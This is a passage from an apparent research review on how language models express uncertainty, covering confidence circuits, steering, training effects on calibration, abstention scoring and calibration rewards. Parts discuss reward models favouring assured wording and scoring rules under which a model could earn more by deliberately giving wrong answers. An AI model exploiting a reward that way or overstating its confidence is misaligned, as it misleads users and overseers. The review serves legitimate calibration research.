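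Zhao and colleagues infer that these parts raise the rating largely regardless of whether the answer is right. But a direct readout of memory would also produce the selected cases. Suppose a model has a firm but false memory that a hare's nest is called a burrow. It will rate "a burrow" high and "a form" low, and both ratings will match its memory. In a control experiment, a different wrong answer changed the ratings about as much as the right answer did. A direct readout could explain this too, since the model had failed every one of these questions and may have been unable to distinguish the right answer from another plausible mistake.

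Sometimes the model rated the right answer higher than its own wrong answer. When Zhao and colleagues analysed those cases in Qwen, they found a different circuit whose top ten parts included none of the original circuit's top ten. Qwen therefore seems to have other parts that can raise its confidence in a right answer, and the study's main results don't cover them.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the confidence circuit with the parts of Qwen that most affected its choice of answer, and judged the two structurally distinct. By their overlap score, however, the two sets shared three of their top ten parts and seven of their top twenty. Qwen has about 600 attention heads and MLPs, so two random lists of ten would usually share none. Even if the sets had no parts in common, the confidence ratings could still depend on the retrieved fact, because later layers can use anything that earlier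 layers have written to the residual stream.

### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of expressing uncertainty in one small model, Qwen3-4B, with its written reasoning switched off. They used 450 short puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. The pencil *is* in the blue box if the text rules out red and white, but only *might* be there if the text rules out just white. Depending on the prompt, the model could express uncertainty by using a word such as "might", replying "I don't know", or giving a rating below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

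The model was consistently certain when it should have been. In the uncertain puzzles, it was wrongly certain in 14% of cases with words, 27% with "I don't know" and 80% with ratings. The 14% figure excludes replies that only listed the possible boxes or repeated the premises.

Mazzaccara and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with interpretable stand-ins, similar to those in the replacement model of Claude. They searched layers 20 to 29 for features that were more active in the uncertain puzzles and that also made "might" or "could" more likely as the next word. Completely suppressing the top 20 of these features reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%, while suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty changed nothing. The researchers conclude that certainty is the default, supported by a broad set of features that are active in both kinds of puzzle, and that a small set of uncertainty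 features has to override it. When those features are too weak, the model answers without hedging.

Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features corrected mistakes, but its success depended heavily on the form of the reply:

| Form of expression | Wrongly certain replies | Replies corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The same features affect both hedging and abstention, although the researchers selected them only by their effect on words like "might". The features also improved hedging in Italian and Chinese. The ratings barely changed because the model already gave the number 5 an average probability of 0.95 in these cases.

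The rating prompt may exaggerate the model's overconfidence. The model had to rate its confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question without first stating an answer. If the text leaves two boxes possible, a model could reasonably be certain that the right reply is "not necessarily" and give a 5 to express that certainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues would count that 5 as an error.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the default seemed to be the reverse, since the "can't answer" features were active until a familiar name suppressed them. The two findings are compatible because the Claude finding concerns whether to answer a question about a person, while the Qwen finding concerns how to word a conclusion from facts in the prompt. A single model could tend to decline questions about unfamiliar people and still state its conclusions too firmly.

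### Testing the repairs

All four studies changed a model's internal activity to make its expressed confidence more appropriate. Success would be good evidence that the fault was in how the model reported its confidence if the changed confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, but lower calibration error alone would not be good evidence of this.

The Brier score helps to tell these apart. As *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* explains, it divides into three parts:

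Brier score = calibration error − sorting power + difficulty of the task

The calibration error here is a squared version of the gap that ECE measures. Sorting power is how much the success rate varies across ratings. Difficulty is a(1 − a), where a is the share of right answers. A model that always states its average accuracy has no calibration error and no sorting power, so its Brier score is a(1 − a).

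Zhao and colleagues changed the ten most important parts of each model, either by replacing their activity with an average or by steering it away from overconfidence. For Llama on PopQA, the results compare as follows with a constant rating:

| Condition | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Activity replaced with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
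| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Always stating 20%, if 20% of answers are right | 0 | 0.160 |

If Llama answered about 20% of these questions correctly, the changes with the best ECE did no better overall than always stating 20% confidence. Steering at a strength of 0.5 had a worse ECE but a better Brier score than the constant, so it probably left some useful differences between the ratings. Choosing the setting by ECE would discard those differences. For Qwen, the strongest steering in the table of results gave an ECE and a Brier score of 0.170 each. A model that always stated 0% confidence and was right 17% of the time would get the same two scores.

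Always stating 50% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.25, however many answers are right. On MMLU's exam questions, Qwen's best score after steering was 0.263, which is worse, and Llama's was 0.242, which is only slightly better. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show more directly whether the ratings had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues did compare their method with ordinary rescaling, which changes the numbers after the model has written them. One rescaling method, fitted on half the PopQA questions, reduced Llama's ECE to 0.008 on the other half. Rescaling can't add information, so a low ECE doesn't show that a model has started using a signal it previously ignored. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't trying to outperform these methods. They present their method's improvement as further evidence that the ten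 parts affect the ratings, and it does support that.

To correct the model's stated confidence on each question, Miao and Ungar read the accuracy probe before the model answers, then choose the steering strength that should make the model state roughly the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered expected calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. But the new confidence is essentially the probe's estimate in the model's words, and printing that estimate next to the answer would serve a user about as well. The probe had already shown that the model's internal activity contains a usable estimate, and the steering result doesn't show that the model can use it by itself.

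Ji and colleagues steered hedging upwards whenever semantic entropy was high but the wording was assertive. Over four models, confident wrong answers fell by about 30% in relative terms. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average shares of all replies changed like this:

| Type of reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong answer, confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong answer, hedged | about 0% | 3.4% |
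| Refusal | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the model refusing to answer rather than hedging better. Some of it also had little to do with the hedging direction. On TriviaQA, pushing the same model in random directions reduced confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, while pushing it in the hedging direction reduced them to 19.0%. The hedging direction did much better than random ones on the other two datasets. On NQ-Open, for example, random pushes reduced the rate from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the hedging direction reduced it to 26.2%. The correlation between hedging and semantic entropy also rose, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had set the strength of each push by the gap between the two.

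*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence for an unused signal. It compares linear probes with verbal confidence in open models. On factual recall and logical reasoning, the probes nearly halved the calibration error and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. The gain in AUROC matters more, since rescaling the stated confidence could not have produced it. The models' internal activity evidently contained some information about correctness that their stated confidence did not reflect. But the probes learned from answers that people had already marked, which the models don't have when they rate their own confidence.

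### From small models to large assistants

The box puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, so Qwen3-4B should say "might" when the text leaves a possibility open, and its memory of facts hardly matters. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes earlier research in which truthfulness probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on tasks of a different kind. The 20 uncertainty features therefore may not respond to weak memory. Researchers could test this by asking Qwen3-4B about people of varying fame and recording when the features are active.

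Miao and Ungar's figures on perpendicular directions come from a base model. Without chat training, it has had little reason to learn how to rate its confidence, so a weak link between its ratings and its accuracy is unsurprising. Directions from base models did change the ratings of the corresponding chat models, so the control over stated confidence seems to survive chat training at least partly. Its link with accuracy may or may not be as weak in chat models. Miao and Ungar also leave open whether their findings hold beyond models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

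The correlations from Ji and colleagues bear more directly on memory, because they come from chat models answering factual questions. They are also the only figures among the four studies that cover a considerably larger model. Llama 3.1 70B's hedging followed semantic entropy more closely than Llama 3.1 8B's on every question set, including TriviaQA, where refusals distort the comparison least. Similarly, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the 9-billion-parameter model's. These models are too few to establish a trend, but they give some reason to expect a closer link in large assistants than in the small models that most of the evidence on internals comes from.

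Even a close correlation would not show that weak memory causes the hedging, because a habit of hedging about obscure subjects could produce the same correlation. Ji and colleagues measured their direction at the end of the question, when such a habit could already have taken effect. To separate habit from memory, researchers would need to compare questions about equally obscure subjects and check whether the model's activations lie further along the hedging direction when its memory is weaker.

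## How training shapes expressions of uncertainty

A model learns to hedge through training, and if it can report the strength of its memory at all, it learns that through training too. Each stage of training affects when the model writes "I don't know" in a different way. In pretraining, the model learns to predict vast amounts of existing text. Developers then fine-tune it on sample conversations, and usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

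### Pretraining and other people's doubts

Pretraining text contains plenty of doubt, but it is the doubt of the people who wrote it. If a forum user writes that she isn't sure what a hare's nest is called, learning to predict her sentence teaches a model when forum users are unsure, but does little to teach it when its own weights lack the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the training text mathematically, assuming that each question receives either its right answer or "I don't know" in fixed proportions. A model that matched the text perfectly would copy those proportions, however well it had memorised the answer.

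Pretraining, however, pushes token probabilities towards good calibration. The training loss is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the text that came next). Suppose each question has two plausible answers, and a model gives its top answer 90% but is right only 70% of the time. Its average loss is 0.76, and lowering the 90% to 70% would cut the loss to 0.61. A simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss as long as such a mismatch remains, so training tends to remove it.

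Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model of this kind must also make mistakes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid replies ÷ wrong replies) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities would misclassify a statement as valid or false, the bracket compares the number of possible valid replies with the number of possible wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound implies that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound sets a minimum error rate but doesn't show whether something inside the model marks which answers are wrong.

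Post-training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compare the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options with its accuracy. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. The charts are now mainly of historical interest, and they cover token probabilities, not the uncertainty GPT-4 expressed in words. The miscalibration may also be easy to correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models tuned on human feedback looked miscalibrated only until the researchers rescaled their scores with a single constant.

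### Learning from examples and ratings

Fine-tuning is the first stage at which developers can tie "I don't know" to the model's own ignorance. This requires choosing examples based on what that model knows. Developers might ask it each question several times, then train it to answer the ones it usually gets right and decline the rest. Moon lists several studies from 2024 that taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Training a model to give answers it doesn't know instead teaches it to state facts it has no memory of. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new facts at first reduced fabrication and later increased it.

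Developers can teach stated confidence in a similar way. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using measured accuracy as the target (recounted in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). If such a target is an average over a whole kind of question, the model can meet it by recognising the kind of question, without drawing on its memory of the individual fact.

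Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually comes next. People can't rate millions of replies, so developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies and use it to do the scoring. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident wording. They took replies that people had preferred or rejected and added random confidence scores. When the same reply appeared once with a score of 7 to 10 and once with a score of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently rated the version with the higher number above the other, even for replies that people had rejected. Few of the replies used to train reward models contain confidence scores, so this may be a general preference for assured language that carried over to numbers.

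The models trained this way behaved as expected given the bias. Before reinforcement learning, Llama 3 8B's stated confidence on a set of common-sense questions was spread over much of the scale. Afterwards, nearly all its ratings were near the top. Across six question sets, ordinary reinforcement learning generally raised accuracy, but it also raised ECE and lowered AUROC. The ratings therefore matched actual accuracy less closely and were worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Ties could explain some of the drop in AUROC, since many answers get the same rating when all the ratings are 9 or 10.

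Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other scores the reply with its confidence removed and then adjusts the result:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its stated confidence, and s is that confidence from 0 to 1. If the average score is 1 and a reply scores 2, the reward is 3 when the model states full confidence and 1 when it states none. If the reply scores 0, the reward is −1 for full confidence and 1 for none. Both remedies gave lower ECE and higher AUROC than ordinary reinforcement learning. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first remedy lowered Llama's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

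Neither remedy uses the correct answers, so the model learns to predict the reward model's score. A well-written but false paragraph on why a hare's nest is called a burrow could still earn high confidence. The adjustment formula also makes the reward linear in the confidence rating s, so the rating with the highest expected reward is always 0 or 1, even when the model has a 60% chance of giving a good reply. The formula can teach a model to tell good replies from bad ones, but not to express degrees of confidence.

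Moon's measurements suggest that the problem occurs with more than one training recipe. He compared the versions of four open model families that developers had released after each training stage. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' token-based confidence and their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points larger after preference tuning than after supervised fine-tuning. Because he compared finished models, two of which share most of their recipe, his results can't isolate the cause as a controlled experiment would.

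### Why grading right answers rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues instead blame the tests developers use to choose their data, methods and models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

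A penalty for errors changes this. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, and let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, this is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain, and at 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

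The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, proposes stating the rule in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. It also demonstrates how accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy. Four models answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, each twice, and then checked whether their two answers agreed. If not, they abstained. The article reports scores with and without a one-point penalty, from which these approximate rates follow:

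| Model | Right / wrong / abstained | With the agreement check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds, but it would move every one of these models down a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The runs date from February 2026, so they don't cover the developers' newer models, but they show that abstention rates among leading products ranged from about 1% to about 33% on the same questions.

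Two smaller OpenAI models differ greatly in how often they abstain. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. When the prompt did not allow abstaining, their accuracy was almost the same, at 21.8% for GPT-5-mini and 20.2% for o4-mini. So they could recall about equally many of these facts, and the gap in abstention must come mainly from training.

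In the same figures, GPT-5-mini answered another 62% of the questions when it had to answer, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right, compared with 43% of those it gave freely. It abstained where its memory was weak. A raised threshold on a useful signal would produce this split, but a trained habit of declining questions about obscure people could produce a similar one.

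### Objections to the scoring argument

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, argues that invented answers are avoidable because a model can always abstain when it is uncertain. If they were inevitable, as some critics believe, any change in scoring would be futile. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound on errors applies to calibrated pretrained models, and post-training can break that calibration.

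A more practical worry is that people seldom state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something. The *Nature* article acknowledges this, and also that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged ones such as "I would guess". It argues that scoring with stated penalties would at least stop putting developers who reduce errors at a disadvantage.

The SimpleQA experiment shows which method a developer who ranks by accuracy would reject, but it also can't establish that benchmarks caused the habits of existing models. Damani and colleagues come closer to a causal test because they used right-or-wrong grading as the training reward. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, but the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50.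 The base model was already very overconfident, and training with this reward made its stated confidence somewhat less reliable.

Moon tests whether models follow a stated rule at all, mainly using 12 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. With the threshold t at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, and some models answered questions at a high threshold that they had declined at a lower one. This happened with up to 40% of the questions. It could not happen if a model compared a fixed estimate with the threshold.

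Such a failure could mean that the models have no usable estimate of p, the probability that an answer is right. So Moon gave each model its own answer, the value of p, and the rule for applying the threshold t. If p is 70%, the model should give the answer when t is 0.5 and withhold it when t is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own memory would abstain badly if it couldn't compare p with t.

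Larger models do better. The four in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, much as GPT-4o did in the experiments with instructed thresholds. But at penalties of 3 and 9, they still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by declining every question. *I-CALM* (2026) also states payoffs in the prompt without retraining the model, and Moon reports that its models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Telling a model that abstention is acceptable seems to have more effect than telling it the exact penalty for a mistake.

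### Training a model to abstain

Developers can instead build the payoff into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a reward for "I don't know" that is between the rewards for wrong and right answers. Raising this reward reduces both errors and right answers, but a moderate reward reduced errors without a severe loss of right answers, particularly in larger models. Supervised training on abstentions beforehand could help a model abstain on more of the questions where it should. If the reward is too high, though, a model can end up abstaining on everything, as Moon reports of another study.

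This kind of training may teach a model to abstain in response to cues in the prompt rather than because its memory is weak. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples in which a stated threshold determined whether it should answer or abstain. The model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't been trained on, and it stopped abstaining when he added a single line to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon had specified earlier, mainly because its decisions often disagreed with the rule it had been taught.

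Applying the threshold outside the model avoids this problem but still relies on an estimate of the model's confidence. Moon used P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, and adjusted it to match accuracy. When the adjustment was fitted on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the external threshold did worse at t = 0.75 than offering the model "I abstain" as a reply. An estimate that is useful on one set of questions can therefore be misleading on another, even if both test recall of facts.

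### Rewards for accurate confidence

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading confidence under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one, and Damani and colleagues add it to the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If q is the stated confidence and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

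reward = v − (q − v)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model maximizes its reward for a given answer by stating its real chance of being right. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

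The first v is necessary. Under the Brier score alone, a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average for an honest attempt, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Including the v raises the average for the honest attempt to 0.36 and leaves the deliberate mistake at 0. Adding v doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the honest attempt earns about −0.07 on average, so the deliberate mistake is again the better choice.

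This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose abstaining earns t, a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, which gives the same break-even point as the penalty version. A model that states q answers at every threshold below q, earning v, and abstains above it, earning t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is:

qv + (1 − q²) ÷ 2

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2qv − q², which equals the RLCR reward because v² = v. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this connection to train a single confidence score that works for every threshold. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) builds on the same framework to identify rewards that a model can't exploit by deliberately answering wrongly.

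Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answer:

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Six other sets: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

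The gain in AUROC on the other six sets is more interesting than the low ECE, which a constant rating can also achieve. Those sets include TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which test memory, whereas uncertainty on HotpotQA came largely from missing paragraphs. A habit specific to HotpotQA, such as checking whether a name occurs in the paragraphs, wouldn't help on questions that come without paragraphs.

Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, starting from the same Qwen model, to predict from the question and written solution whether the ordinarily trained model was right. The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.66, but reached only 0.58 on the other sets. If RLCR had taught only cues that any reader could see, the classifier should have learned them equally well. The comparison is inexact because the classifier judged a different model's answers, but it suggests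 that a model trained to rate its own answers learns something more general.

Part of what transfers to new subjects seems to depend on the analysis of its uncertainty that the RLCR model writes before it states a number. When the researchers told it to skip this analysis, its Brier score on the other sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50% but still far better than the ordinarily trained model's 0.46. What transferred without the analysis may therefore have been mostly a lower level of confidence. The ratings were more informative when the model wrote the analysis, but it could have inferred them from that text, like the ratings that DeepSeek gave after long reasoning. The model also remained overconfident on new subjects, where its ratings for contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

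*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that the model states about its reasoning. *ConfTuner* (2025), which outperformed the training by Seo and colleagues, does not use reinforcement learning. It applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities of the possible confidence words, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the word closest to its actual chance of being right. Each training example needs a question, an answer and a label for whether the answer is correct, but no target confidence.

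### Distilling repeated answers into one rating

Developers could also estimate memory strength from repeated answers and train the model to state it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this approach with Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. A linear probe on a middle layer reached 0.837, so the model's internal activity contained much better information than its ratings did.

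Cacioli asked the model 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, counted the right answers, and turned the count into a target, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by the target, using only the 1,107 questions on which that answer was right, so that the model wouldn't train on falsehoods. He had registered the plan, including this filter, in advance.

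The experiment failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, about the level of chance, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, because a question whose most common answer is right usually gets a high count. Almost every remaining target was 95%, so the model could match nearly all of them by always writing 95%.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. The model now gave a rating of 95% to about half of its answers and 5% to nearly all the others. It was right on 77.1% of the first group and 22.3% of the second. The training data encouraged these two ratings, because the model had got 85% of the questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. But he made the change after seeing the first result, and used one model and one training run, so the result needs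 independent replication.

As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of the model with the targets shuffled between questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so learning the format alone can't explain the original result. The control doesn't rule out topic or rarity as cues, because shuffling breaks the link between the targets and every property of the question, including whether it mentions a famous name. Cacioli lists such surface features among the threats to his conclusion.

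Accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points in the second run, nearly the same as in the first, so training on the model's own wrong answers probably didn't cause most of the drop. Fine-tuning also changed which answers the model gave, so some of the gain in AUROC might come from the new answers being easier to judge. Cacioli suggests a cleaner design in which the model repeats its original answer word for word and adds only the rating.

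### Access to a signal or better cues

New subjects are the best available test of what these methods teach. A model that had learned which trivia topics are hard would gain little on exam questions, whereas one that had learned to use a general signal of its own reliability should keep most of its gain. The AUROC figures before and after training are:

| Training | Similar questions | New subjects |
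|---|---|---|
| Contrasting answers to trivia, Gemma 2 9B (Seo and colleagues) | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.66 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B (Damani and colleagues) | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| RLCR on mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B (Damani and colleagues) | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Distilled answers to trivia, Gemma 3 4B (Cacioli) | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.62 |

Some of the gain carried over in all four cases, so none of these models can have learned only the topics in its training set. In three of the cases, however, well over a third of the gain was lost or the remaining AUROC was modest. The distilled model's result on exam questions is particularly hard to interpret, because its accuracy on them rose from 54% to 77% while its answers also changed to a shorter format. The model is unlikely to have learned that many new facts from trivia, and Cacioli suggests the shorter format as one possible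 reason for the increase.

Transfer to new subjects also doesn't rule out that a model relies on cues that work in every subject. Rare names and very specific questions tend to go with wrong answers in both trivia and exams, so a model that learned to give low confidence in those cases would improve on both. Chat training may already use one such cue by linking refusals to the base model's learned ability to recognize names. A test on new subjects would also have to hold the familiarity of names constant to rule out this kind of cue.

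## Why a model may name a source while disclaiming knowledge

A model sometimes gives a partial attribution, which names or narrows down a source in the same reply that disclaims knowledge of it. Suppose someone pastes in a few lines of free verse and asks who wrote them. To take two invented examples, the model might reply "I can't identify this poem. It is by Amy Lowell" or "I don't know who wrote this, but it looks like Imagist verse from the 1910s." The first reply seems to contradict itself, while the second is consistent but still conveys a good deal about a poem the model has failed to identify. Claude did much the same with Josh Batson when it guessed at his profession but named no paper.

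### How a disclaimer and an attribution can coexist

The model might apply its confidence threshold to each claim separately. Suppose that, given the poem, it assigns a probability of 0.35 to Amy Lowell being the author, 0.20 to H.D., 0.15 to Richard Aldington and 0.10 to F. S. Flint. All four were Imagists writing in the 1910s, so the chance that the poem comes from that decade and school is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.60, the model should give the decade and school but withhold the name. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a threshold of 0.60 means a penalty of 1.5 points for a mistake. Naming Lowell would score 0.35 − 0.65 × 1.5 = −0.625 points on average, while giving the decade and school would score 0.80 − 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.50. A broad claim is never less likely than a narrower claim that implies it, so such a threshold always favours general claims over names.

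A single threshold explains the reply about Imagism but not the one that names Lowell. The Lowell reply would require a lower threshold for mentioning a guess, perhaps 0.30, so that the model could give a name with a 0.35 chance of being right, along with a warning. Even then, the model should write "possibly Amy Lowell", not "It is by Amy Lowell".

A flat disclaimer followed by a name is easier to explain if the disclaimer is a stock phrase. The model may have learned to open with "I can't identify this" whenever someone asks about an untitled passage. If the phrase doesn't affect recall, the model can still name the source. When Kazei steered Qwen3 1.7B strongly towards refusal, the model often gave a disclaimer and then an answer, which shows that a model can produce such replies.

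The two explanations predict different effects of stronger memory. Suppose the chance of correctly naming Lowell rose from 0.35 to 0.70. A model that disclaims knowledge below a threshold of 0.60 would drop the disclaimer, but a model repeating a stock phrase would use it as often as before. Researchers would have to keep the type of request and the author's fame the same, because a stock phrase tied to obscure authors would also be rarer for better-known ones. They could, for example, compare often-quoted and rarely quoted passages from the same book.

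The model might also recognise a style without remembering the poem, in which case it can name the poet and disclaim knowledge of the poem without contradiction. If this explanation is right, the model should name poets even for passages that were never in its training data, such as a skilful imitation of Lowell, and its wrong answers should tend to be poets with a similar style, such as H.D. Familiarity with a person's name can have a similar effect, as when Claude recognised Andrej Karpathy and credited him with somebody else's paper.

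These explanations can combine. Style might supply the 0.35 for Lowell, and a threshold might then determine whether the name appears in the reply.

### Forced answers to declined questions

If disclaiming knowledge doesn't remove what a model recalls, the model should often be right when made to answer questions it has declined. Moon provides a fairly direct test with open trivia questions. In one condition, the prompt told the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 50%, and to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The model declined 483 of 500 questions. When another prompt forbade abstaining, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly. Lucky guesses are unlikely on most open questions, so the model had been able to answer about 155 of the questions it declined.

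Declining was reasonable for the group as a whole, because its 32% success rate was below the 50% threshold, but the group probably included many questions that the model should have answered. Averaged over Moon's 12 main models, P(True), adjusted to match accuracy, was above 50% for 46% of the same questions, and the forced answers to these were right 71% of the time. When told to reply "I abstain" or give only an answer, the models answered just 7% of the questions.

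The few questions the models answered were easier for them than the rest. When the prompt forbade abstaining, they got 85% of these right, compared with 47% of all 500. A stock phrase inserted regardless of memory would not produce this difference, but a very high threshold for answering would. The models may also have been responding to some visible sign of an easy question, such as a famous name.

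This kind of selection can fail on harder questions. When the prompt stated a 75% threshold, OLMo 3 declined 88% of 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and all 24 of its answers were wrong. It got only 6% of the 200 questions right when the prompt stated no rule, so 24 answers chosen at random would probably have included only one or two right ones. The result is consistent with no selection.

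Small changes to the prompt also had a large effect on how often OLMo 3 disclaimed knowledge. With the threshold at 75%, about 38% of its replies did not open with a disclaimer. This rose to 97% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, and fell to 3% with the instruction about "I abstain". Its choice often varied even when the wording was identical. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions, OLMo 3 answered all five times or abstained all five times on only 45% of them. On many questions, it therefore seems to be similarly likely to disclaim or answer, which could make it easier for both to appear in one reply.

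### An estimate for GPT-4o

The multiple-choice study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues allows a similar estimate for a larger model. The share of all questions that GPT-4o got right fell from 63.7% to 30.0% when it could decline, which it did 56.6% of the time. If its choices on the questions it answered were the same in both rounds, its accuracy on the ones it declined would have been:

(63.7 − 30.0) ÷ 56.6 ≈ 60%

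Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was right on 69% of the questions it chose to answer, so by this estimate the questions it declined were only slightly harder for it.

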